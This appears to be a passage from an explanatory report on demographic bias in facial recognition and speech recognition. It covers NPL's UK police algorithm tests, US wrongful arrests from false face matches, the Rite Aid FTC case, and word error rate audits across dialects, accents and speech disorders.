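NPL considers a system equitable if it meets any one of three criteria. The first is that the groups show no difference, for example because the threshold excludes every false positive. The second is that the difference is not statistically significant. The third is that the difference has no real consequence for the people it affects, given the threshold and database that police use.

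At a threshold of 0.90, Cognitec's software produces no false positives, so it meets the criterion of no difference on that measure. Its rate of missed matches differs significantly between ethnic groups, so it can meet the standard there only if the consequences are negligible. In its report on the Idemia software, NPL argues that a missed match generally has little effect on the person in the picture, whom police treat as absent from the database. This argument leaves out the victim, whose case may go unsolved.

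At a threshold of 0.80, false positives also differ significantly between demographic groups. A false positive can make someone a suspect because their old custody photograph resembles the probe image. NPL assessed only the algorithm, not whether officers would notice such mistakes.

The number of people at risk in each group also depends on whom police search for. NPL calculated who would appear as the top wrong candidate at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of those candidates would be Black women and 4% white men. If searches followed the arrest figures, 9% would be Black women and 29% white men.

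These shares support NPL's conclusion that the mix of searches can matter more than bias in the algorithm, but that bias still has a large effect. In the arrest-based mix, Black women would account for 1% of the searches and 9% of the wrong candidates, while white men would account for 69% of the searches and 29% of the wrong candidates.

Applying a threshold makes this imbalance worse in relative terms, but it reduces the number of people wrongly returned from both groups. With no threshold, 100 searches for people who are not in the database would put about 4 Black women and 47 white men at the top of the list. At a threshold of 0.70, only 13 of the searches would return anybody, and the top matches would include about 1 Black woman and 4 white men.

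### The 2024 reversal

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, published NPL's report. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold. It reversed that order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, according to Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

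The council accepts in its documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced the impact of bias by race, age and gender. It adds that the higher threshold "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and that forces were complaining that a once effective tactic now had limited benefit. The Home Office says in defence that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match.

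Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, replied that "convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and added that false matches waste police time. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed not to have been told about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias cooperation on governance* quotes elected police and crime commissioners as writing that "policing cannot be left to mark its own homework". The commissioners also complained that officials had known of the failures without telling the communities affected.

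The fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how many useful leads police lost, because a possible match can be wrong. On NPL's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would lose only about 7% of correct matches. If the same was true of real searches, most of the results that disappeared were false. But a blurred CCTV still usually scores lower against the right person than a sharp photograph does, so the stricter threshold may also have removed many correct matches. Forces could settle the question by counting how many candidates investigators later confirmed at each threshold, but Wilding and Boffey report no such count.

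The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold is now in use. The government's *Summary* gives the chance of finding a person who is in the database as over 99% at the operational setting. In NPL's results, the overall figure is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and lower at any stricter threshold. The operational threshold is therefore probably no higher than about 0.80, where the false positive rate for Black people was already 5.5% in the test.

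Police were choosing between thresholds on software that Cognitec released in 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the current version is 5.9 and that the company says its upgrades have greatly reduced bias. NIST's figures show some improvement between Cognitec's 2018 and 2024 submissions, with the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, falling from 1.9% to 0.5%. Updating the software might have made it easier to reduce bias while keeping searches useful, but NPL has not tested the newer version on its British photographs.

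### The Idemia replacement

The Home Office chose a different supplier, Idemia, for a new national matching service. NPL tested the replacement software on the same volunteers and a nearly identical database. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. Correct matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922, and the best wrong candidates between 1,077 and 3,051. Since these ranges do not overlap, any threshold between them, such as 3,500, gives no errors of either kind for any group.

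Perfect results make it hard to tell whether the software is less biased or just more accurate. Lower thresholds are more informative, because they produce enough false positives to compare the two products at similar overall rates:

| Software and threshold | Everyone | Asian | Black | White | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2,212 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
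| Idemia, 2,010 | 5.0% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Idemia, 1,860 | 10.0% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| Cognitec, 0.75 | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% |

Idemia's false positive rate for Black people is between 1.5 and 1.9 times its rate for white people at these thresholds. For Cognitec, the ratio is about 10 at a threshold of 0.75 and far higher, though uncertain, at 0.80. The replacement is therefore fairer and more accurate, but some differences remain. At a threshold of 2,010, people under 42 had significantly more false positives than older people. At a very strict threshold of 7,727, the software found a significantly smaller share of Black women (90.2%) than of Black men (95.3%).

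The larger database is probably not a serious problem for Idemia. Between thresholds of 1,860 and 2,343, the overall false positive rate fell tenfold, from 10% to 1%. If it keeps falling at that pace as the threshold rises, a threshold of 3,500 would give a rate of about 0.004% on the test database and 0.4% on a balanced database a hundred times as large.

Poor photographs are a greater worry because they lower the scores of correct matches, which might then fall below 3,500. NPL notes that police may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. If forces lower it to recover lost leads, as they did with Cognitec, some of the gap could return.

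Official claims about the new software have become stronger. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test said only that some settings give high accuracy with no significant demographic variation, and it promised to monitor the service in use. Eleven months later, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". NPL's results support the earlier wording, because they cover one set of mostly good photographs and include thresholds at which groups differ.

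The replacement is also late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to be operational in 2026, but according to the November 2026 announcement, forces can introduce it from 2027. Meanwhile, the police inspectorate has found that the algorithm used for these searches is still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

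### Live cameras

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, a much smaller database of people the police are looking for. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST. A false positive here affects the passer-by, whom an officer may stop within minutes.

NPL (2023) first tested NEC's NeoFace, the system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, NPL found settings at which live results did not differ significantly between groups, and found no demographic variation in searches of stored images. NPL recommends a threshold of 0.64 for NEC's live system, which uses a scale unrelated to Cognitec's. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*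 reports that the Metropolitan Police has used 0.64 since July 2024, up from an earlier minimum of 0.6. It also reports that forces can lower the threshold without a judge's approval.

NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) examined a competing product using recordings from the summer of 2022, when the volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each, among crowds of pedestrians. NPL played the recordings through Corsight's software with a watchlist of 180,000 images. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software recognised the volunteers on 89.3% of their passes when they were on the watchlist. When they were not, it gave seven false alerts in nearly 4,000 passes, a rate of 0.17%.

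Operational watchlists are smaller, and NPL assumes that the false positive rate falls in proportion to watchlist size. At a threshold of 55, that gives about one false alert in 5,700 passes with 18,000 images and one in 57,000 with 1,800. The assumption is reasonable while the rate is low, because the search formula then makes the rate almost proportional to the number of images.

By the same arithmetic, the number of images can change whether a system is judged fair. At a threshold of 50, the false positive rate for Black women was 2.67%, and no white volunteer had a false alert. Police guidance suggests an upper limit of one false alert in 1,000 people in most situations. With 18,000 images, the expected rate for Black women is about one in 375, so NPL judged the system not equitable. With 1,800 images, the rate is about one in 3,700, so the same software passes at the same threshold.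 Black women would still have most of the false alerts, but NPL considers these rare enough not to matter.

At a threshold of 55, NPL called the system equitable for both watchlist sizes because the differences were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of equality. All seven false alerts came from three people, and the group rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. NPL acknowledges that there were too few alerts to reveal a demographic pattern. With 18,000 images, the expected rate for Black women is one in 1,200, which is only just within the guidance, and its standard error is as large as the rate. At 61 and above there were no false alerts, but the software missed more matches. It recognised 83.1% of the passes at 63.

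Contrary to the usual pattern for missed matches, the software recognised Black men most often (94%) and white men least often (86%) at a threshold of 55, though the variation between groups was not statistically significant. Recognition rates varied slightly more by day and place, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. More of the Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly Circus day, so better conditions may explain some of their advantage.

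The ICO reported in a March 2026 blog post, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, that Essex Police had paused its live facial recognition deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. The post did not name the software or include the force's figures. The ICO now wants every force to test routinely for discriminatory results, including any caused by who is put on the watchlist.

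## From a wrong match to a wrongful arrest

A false match does harm only when people act on it. Several people are involved in getting from a police search to an arrest: the officer who chooses the probe image, the operator who reviews the candidates, the investigator, the witness and the judge who signs the warrant. Any of them can catch a wrong match or make it look more certain than it is.

In Robert Dillon's case, all of these steps failed. In August 2024 police arrested Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. Most of the details come from *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed by his lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Florida, so they give his side of the dispute. The city told News From The States that it does not comment on pending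 litigation.

### One search, from the camera to the warrant

In November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach twice asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The restaurant's cameras recorded him, and an officer apparently photographed the computer screen with a phone instead of copying the video. The photographs showed the man's face partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The manager said the man was a regular customer, so older footage might have shown him more clearly. The complaint alleges that the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, never looked for it.

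A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched for the face in FACES, a system that the Pinellas County sheriff runs for police across Florida. In 2022 it held more than 38.5 million mug shots and driver's licence photographs. In a database that large, even a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 38 wrong faces per search on average. According to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, FACES uses algorithms from Idemia, whose software did well in NPL's test. But even an excellent algorithm can only rank the wrong people if the culprit is not in the database.

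The sergeant reported that Dillon was a "93% match on facial features". That does not mean there was a 93% chance that Dillon was the man in the image. O'Connell needed to know how many candidates the search had returned, how high the others had scored and how poor the image was. According to the complaint, the sergeant told him none of this, and there is no sign that O'Connell asked.

O'Connell phoned Dillon, who said that he had never visited the town and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. A colleague then showed six photographs to the restaurant manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was completely sure. She had been working that night but had not followed the man's conversation with the girl. Two days later, a check of licence plate cameras found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county around the date of the incident. That alone could not clear him,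 but it made it harder to believe that he was a regular customer, given that he lived 300 miles away.

The July 2024 warrant application included the 93% score and the manager's choice. It left out Dillon's denial, the scar, the licence plate check and the fact that the suspect was a regular. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks of the arrest, but Dillon told Good Morning America that clearing his record took nearly a year.

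### Why a line-up adds so little

Police build a photo line-up by placing the suspect among "fillers", people known to be innocent who look similar to the suspect. This works reasonably well when police suspect someone for a reason other than appearance. An innocent suspect then looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, and a mistaken witness could pick any of them.

A face search removes that protection because it selects the suspect for looking like the culprit. Police choose the fillers to look like the suspect, so the fillers usually resemble the culprit less. An innocent suspect is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, and a witness who picks that person largely repeats the software's mistake.

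A hypothetical example shows how much weight the line-up loses as evidence. Suppose a match has an even chance of being right, and a witness picks the real culprit from six photographs 60% of the time. When the culprit is absent, the witness still picks somebody half the time.

| | Ordinary line-up | Line-up built around a lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent suspect's share of mistaken choices | one sixth | four fifths |
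| Chance that the witness picks an innocent suspect | 8.3% | 40% |
| How many times likelier the choice is if the suspect is guilty | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Chance of guilt after one witness picks the suspect | 88% | 60% |
| Chance of guilt after two witnesses pick the suspect | 98% | 69% |

The last row is based on the assumption that the two witnesses choose independently. Even then, if both confidently identify a suspect who looks like the culprit, there is almost a one in three chance that the police have the wrong person.

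Jalil Richardson, a Black man from Charlotte, North Carolina, went to jail after facial recognition software and two witnesses wrongly identified him as the seller of a stolen car. A man in Jacksonville had bought the car in April 2025. According to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*, a deputy searched for the seller using surveillance video and a fake Georgia identity card. The software gave Richardson a score of 85%, and the buyer and his brother each picked him from a line-up. Prosecutors told Action News Jax that this was enough for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

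Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home and job* reports that Richardson spent 33 days in jail in Charlotte and another 50 in Jacksonville. His time cards showed he had been at work nearly 400 miles away, and prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. By then he had lost custody of two of his children.

The sheriff's office denies that face recognition was the deciding factor, but neither witness would have seen Richardson's photograph without the search. The office points out that both witnesses had spent about half an hour with the seller, much longer than most eyewitnesses get. That is a good reason to trust their memory of the seller's face, though a lookalike can still fool someone who remembers a face well.

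The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, had earlier said that if an officer offered a match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". Requiring more than a match achieves little if police can get the additional evidence from a line-up built on that match. Useful confirmation has to come from something unrelated to the person's appearance, such as phone location, payment records or work records. Police could have looked for all of these before arresting either man.

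### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

Detroit police had made the same mistake in the case that first drew wide attention to the problem. While they were investigating the 2018 theft of watches from a shop, a search using a blurred surveillance image led them to Robert Williams's driver's licence photograph. They then showed a line-up to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video, so the contractor was comparing Williams with the same footage that the software had used.

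In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and detained him for about thirty hours. Prosecutors later dropped the charge, and he sued. Under a settlement of June 2024, Detroit paid him $300,000 and accepted new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years:

- Police may not arrest anyone on the strength of a face match alone, or of a match followed directly by a line-up.
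- They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they put someone found by face recognition in a line-up.
- They must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- They must review every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The second rule addresses the weakness and would have stopped the line-up in Dillon's case. According to the complaint, O'Connell requested that line-up solely because of the search result.

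### How well people check the software

British police rely on two human checks. According to the UK government, a trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image, and an investigating officer then reviews any match and considers the other evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that checks like these may not catch the software's errors. The software is often better than people at matching faces, and it tends to make mistakes on faces that people also find difficult.

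Experiments support the warning. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on a system for detecting fraud in passport applications. Participants looked for a target face among candidates that the software had picked from a large database. When the target was an adult, they gave the wrong answer more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better, but were still wrong around 30% of the time. These error rates include missed matches as well as wrong choices, so they do not measure how often a reviewer would accuse an innocent person.

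What reviewers have been told also influences them. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces looked. Some first saw a label saying that a computer, or another person, had judged the two faces to be the same or different. The labels moved their ratings by about one step on the scale. The source of the label made no difference, although the volunteers trusted human judgement less.

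The labels changed how much similarity the volunteers required before accepting a match, but not how well they told matching pairs from non-matching ones. An operator who opens a file marked "93% match" is therefore likely to accept a weaker resemblance than one who sees two unmarked photographs. A second reviewer adds more protection if the police hide the score and the first reviewer's answer from them.

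### What the known arrests can show

In June 2026, Dillon's lawyers counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States. The people named in their complaint total 15 only if Willie Allen Lynch is included. Jacksonville police arrested Lynch over a $50 drug deal in 2015. He said the match was wrong, but a court convicted him, and he never obtained the records he needed to challenge the software. Without him, the total is 14, the same figure Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave when Richardson's case became public.

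Other sources give different totals. In March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine cases. News4JAX (2026) attributes a figure of more than two dozen to Dillon's lawyers, but their complaint does not support it.

At least nine of the 14 people are Black, including all six whose cases were public by the end of 2023. Later cases are more racially varied. Angela Lipps, a white woman from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. The suspect in Dillon's case was also white.

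We would expect this racial pattern from software that produces more false matches for Black people, but we can't tell from the list how much of it the software caused. If two-thirds of the people wrongly arrested were Black, the software could have been wrong twice as often about Black people while police searched for equal numbers of Black and white suspects. The software could also have been unbiased while police searched for twice as many Black suspects as white ones. Three of the first six arrests took place in Detroit, where more than three-quarters of residents are Black, so whom police searched for probably explains part of the pattern.

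Poor images and careless police work also contributed to wrongful arrests. In St Louis, police identified Christopher Gatlin from a grainy picture of a hooded and partly hidden face, and he spent 17 months in jail. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. Better software might have produced a different name in either case, but ordinary checks could have prevented both arrests.

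The list also doesn't give an error rate. New York police alone made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, but nobody knows how many of those people were innocent. A mistake usually becomes known only if the person has a strong alibi and finds a lawyer or a journalist. Even then it can take years. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. An innocent person who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence may never appear on the list.

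The cases are better evidence of how the safeguards fail. According to the complaint, a witness picked the wrongly matched person from a photo line-up in more than half of them. That is too often to blame on one department's bad practice.

### What the British inspectors found

When the NPL results came out in December 2025, the UK government said police were confident that their training and working practices protected the public from the software's bias. APCC (2025), the association of elected police commissioners, knew of no individual whom the bias had harmed, but attributed this more to luck than to design. Ministers asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine whether the bias had affected anyone, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

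In November 2026, the inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence" and needed further enquiries before they acted on it, according to Bot Mutiny. Others knew but did not always make enough enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Some users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces. Forces had also kept custody images that they should have deleted, so searches could still match people who should no longer be in the database.

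Police also did not always log their searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Without a log, a person may never learn why they became a suspect, and inspectors cannot count the mistakes. Any count of wrongful arrests in Britain may therefore be too low. In August 2026 the ICO had already reported gaps in staff training and senior oversight after auditing a sample of forces, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

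CaraComp also reports the inspectorate's finding that police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. Somebody had to decide whether a candidate was the right person in about 216,000 searches. If reviewers wrongly accepted a candidate in 1% of those, more than 2,000 searches a year would point investigators towards an innocent person.

A possible match often produces no useful lead. In Scotland, 4,006 searches produced 81 confirmed matches or leads, about 2%, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier percentage, because it includes searches of a database of child abuse images and counts only results that proved useful. But the gap suggests that reviewers reject most of what the software returns, and the danger lies in the wrong matches they accept.

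### Who is chosen for a scan

Some British police officers can now photograph a person during a street encounter with a phone app that compares the picture with a watchlist, according to Computer Weekly. Merseyside Police told Liberty Investigates (*Police expand use of facial recognition apps*) that its officers use the app only after trying all other reasonable ways of identifying someone. The officer still decides whom to photograph, so unequal treatment can begin before the software runs.

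In South Wales, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those whom officers chose to scan in 2025 but about 7% of the population, according to figures that Bot Mutiny reports from a freedom of information request. Relative to population, they were about four times as likely as white people to be scanned. This does not prove that officers discriminated, because they may make most of their scans in city centres, where the people on the street are more diverse than the residents of the whole police area. A fairer test would compare the people scanned with the people officers encountered, and consider the reason officers recorded for each scan.

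Whatever the reason for the imbalance, people from ethnic minorities would face about four times as many false matches per head even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. If its false match rate were also twice as high for them, they would face more than eight times as many.

### Rite Aid

In a shop, a false match can lead to a confrontation within minutes, without a warrant. Rite Aid, the American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. It built a watchlist of people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, often using poor-quality images from security cameras or phones. When the system reported a match, employees followed customers around the store, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. In one case, they searched an 11-year-old girl.

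In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged in a complaint that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, trained employees properly or tracked false matches. During one five-day period, the system generated more than 900 alerts for a single watchlist picture in more than 130 stores. No shoplifter could have visited that many stores in five days, so a simple check of the alerts would have exposed the fault.

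The FTC also found two kinds of racial inequality. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores it chose for face recognition were in other areas. False matches were also more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. The algorithm may have caused this difference, but the FTC compared neighbourhoods rather than individual customers, so worse pictures in some stores could also have contributed.

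Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement. Besides the five-year ban on face recognition, the order required the company to delete the photographs it had collected and any algorithms it had built from them. If it uses a similar system after the ban, it must tell customers when it adds them to a watchlist, investigate their complaints, and stop using the system if it cannot control the risk of harm.

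## Speech recognition and medical image tools

Auditors count speech recognition errors word by word because a transcribed sentence, unlike a face match, can be partly right. Even a mostly correct transcription can change the sentence's meaning. Auditors score medical image tools against doctors' diagnoses, which may be wrong more often for some groups than for others.

### Word error rate

Auditors compare the software's transcript with one that a person has made. They count the substitutions S (a wrong word in place of the right one), the deletions D (missing words) and the insertions I (extra words), and divide the total by N, the number of words spoken:

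WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a nurse says "please take two tablets after dinner with water", and the software writes "take ten tablets after your dinner with water". It has dropped "please", replaced "two" with "ten" and added "your". That makes three errors in eight spoken words, a word error rate of 37.5%. Only the change from "two" to "ten" is dangerous, but all three errors count equally. Because extra words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

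The result also depends on how auditors tidy the transcripts before comparing them. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial services on speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. With little tidying, OpenAI's Whisper made fewer errors than Amazon's service. When the researchers removed filler words, half-spoken words and repetitions from both transcripts, Amazon's service made fewer. The six people with aphasia who gave a preference all chose the most heavily tidied version as closest to what they had meant.

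### Five commercial systems in 2020

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The 73 Black speakers came from Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and the small town of Princeville, North Carolina. The 42 white speakers came from two places in California. The researchers matched 2,141 clips from each group by length and by the speaker's age and gender, for a total of 19.8 hours of speech.

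The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates (27% and 15%) and Apple's had the highest (45% and 23%). Black men had the highest average rate (41%), followed by Black women (30%), white men (21%) and white women (17%). The gender classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, so the group with the most errors can differ between technologies.

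The averages understate the practical difference. The word error rate was above 50% for 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of the clips of white speakers. If transcripts that inaccurate are useless, clips of Black speakers produced useless transcripts about 14 times as often, although the average error rates differ by a factor of less than two.

Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause. Speech recognition systems of the time generally had an acoustic model, which links sounds to possible words, and a language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow each other. Vocabulary could not explain the gap. The vocabulary of Google's system, for example, included at least 98.7% of the words the Black speakers used and 98.6% of those the white speakers used.

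The companies' language models were not public, so the researchers used three public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words in a model's predictions. Lower perplexity means the text is easier to predict. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' words and 55 for the white speakers'. On that evidence, the Black speakers should have been slightly easier to transcribe.

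Finally, the researchers found 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. With identical words, only the sound could differ:

| System | Word error rate, Black speakers | Word error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
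| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the systems had trouble with pronunciation, rhythm and pitch, probably because the training recordings included too few Black speakers. The phrases are good evidence that sound alone can produce a large gap. The evidence against grammar as a further cause is weaker, because the Black speakers in the sample used fewer different words, which makes text easier to predict and could hide a difficulty with grammar. GPT-2 was worse at predicting some African American grammar, with a perplexity of 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor".

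Later work suggests that grammar does matter. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, ran five systems on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. They compared leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", with dropping a final consonant, as in "tes'" for "test". Leaving out the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than dropping the consonant, which mostly affected the word it belonged to. When both occurred, their effects added up but did not reinforce each other, though the study could not rule out a moderate interaction.

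Another weakness of the 2020 audit is that its Black and white speakers lived in different parts of the country. However, the median error rate for Black speakers in Rochester was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento, while for Black speakers in Princeville it was 38%. Rochester's speakers used about five features of African American English per hundred words, and Princeville's about nineteen. The systems therefore seem to have been less accurate on this dialect, which many Black Americans speak to varying degrees. But only 13 speakers came from Rochester, and the Princeville interviews were old cassette recordings, so dialect may not explain the whole difference between the two places.

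### Systems released since 2021

Speech recognition has improved greatly, but the gap between accents has not reliably closed. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, it compared the word error rate for a standard accent, American or southern British, with that for the accent with the highest average error rate. The average gap across the 16 systems ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese speakers of English reading from *The Little Prince*.

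The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. With 16 systems, the correlation between release date and gap must be about −0.5 or stronger to be significant, so the test could have missed modest improvements in the other sets. The gap is also measured using the accent with the most errors, which makes it larger than it would be for a typical minority accent. However, in the British and Irish recordings, which had shown the clearest improvement, the gap grew again with the latest releases, and Meta's Omnilingual, the most recent system tested, was back at the 9-point average.

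A later release can also be much worse for some speakers. In one dataset, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 percentage points higher with Meta's MMS, built to cover more than a thousand languages, than with an earlier version of Whisper. Customers can avoid such a system if they know about the problem, but developers' own tests may not reveal it. Only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in these systems' technical reports took any account of varied accents.

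Mojarad and Tang similarly found that larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the extra errors associated with the two dialect features. Their study had no white comparison group, so it does not update the 2020 figures of 35% and 19%.

*Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups* (Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg, 2026) tested nine systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI on Dutch speech from the Netherlands and Flanders. Most did worse on native-speaking children than on teenagers. For most systems, limited command of the language and severe speech impairment affected performance more than gender or region did. Company updates did not always reduce the gaps between groups.

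*Voice of India* (2026), a large Indian benchmark, reports more favourable results. The gap between the sexes was 3.1% to 4.3%, in women's favour. Speakers aged 18 to 22 had higher error rates than those over 46. Richer speakers had slightly higher rates than poorer ones, possibly because they mix languages more. Recording quality made a larger difference. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an error rate of 13.4% on the best quarter of the recordings and 23.4% on the worst. A system that treats every voice equally could therefore still serve a group worse if its members tend to have cheaper phones or noisier homes.

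The type of speech also affects error rates, which makes different audits hard to compare. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used systems and found an average word error rate of 4.1% on English speakers reading aloud and 19.9% on English conversation. A system tested in 2026 on sentences read aloud may therefore appear to have solved a problem that the 2020 audit measured in interviews.

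### Why audits disagree about gender

Speech recognition audits have found more errors for women in some cases and for men in others. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attribute much of this disagreement to differences in method. In the Fair-speech collection, for example, the error rate was twice as high for men as for women, but the men were also far more likely to be African American, so differences in dialect may explain part of the apparent gender gap.

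Herron and colleagues also want auditors to count speakers instead of clips, since clips of one person, like photographs of one face, are not independent. They estimate that error rates vary between speakers with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The number of speakers per group needed to detect a 10-point gap is then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.10² ≈ 35

where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Recording each person for longer helps only a little, because it does not reduce the differences between people.

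Koenecke and colleagues calculated their standard errors from clips rather than speakers, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The main finding still holds when speakers are counted instead. With 73 and 42 speakers in the two groups and the same 15-point standard deviation, the 16-point racial gap has a standard error of about 3 points.

### Speech disorders

The largest gaps affect people with speech disorders, some of whom depend on voice control because they cannot easily type. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on speech from people with dysarthria, a loss of control over the muscles used in speaking. The leading services had word error rates of about 1% to 2% for mild cases, but every service exceeded 51% for severe cases. General AI models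 that accept audio, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better on severe cases than ordinary speech recognition. The exact figures are uncertain because the recordings came from only eight people, two with mild and four with severe dysarthria, but a gap of about fifty points is too large to dismiss.

Mei and colleagues studied far more speakers, 321 with aphasia and 216 without. Microsoft's service had the highest error rates, 17% for people with aphasia and 9% for the others, and Rev AI's had the lowest, 12% and 6%. They collected these transcripts in October 2023, and at least Google has replaced its system since then. The error rate also varied widely with the type of aphasia. It was 11.7% for anomic aphasia, a mild form in which speech remains fluent, and 30.5% for global aphasia, the most severe form. Whisper ranked third of the six services on the mild form and last on the severe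 one.

A system that ranks well on ordinary speech can rank poorly on impaired speech. Google's Chirp 2 was the most accurate system on Zhang and colleagues' recordings of people without dysarthria, but the least accurate on a Dutch man with severe dysarthria. It often inserted text that he had not said. These insertions, called hallucinations, can do more harm than an obvious gap in the transcript because readers may not notice them.

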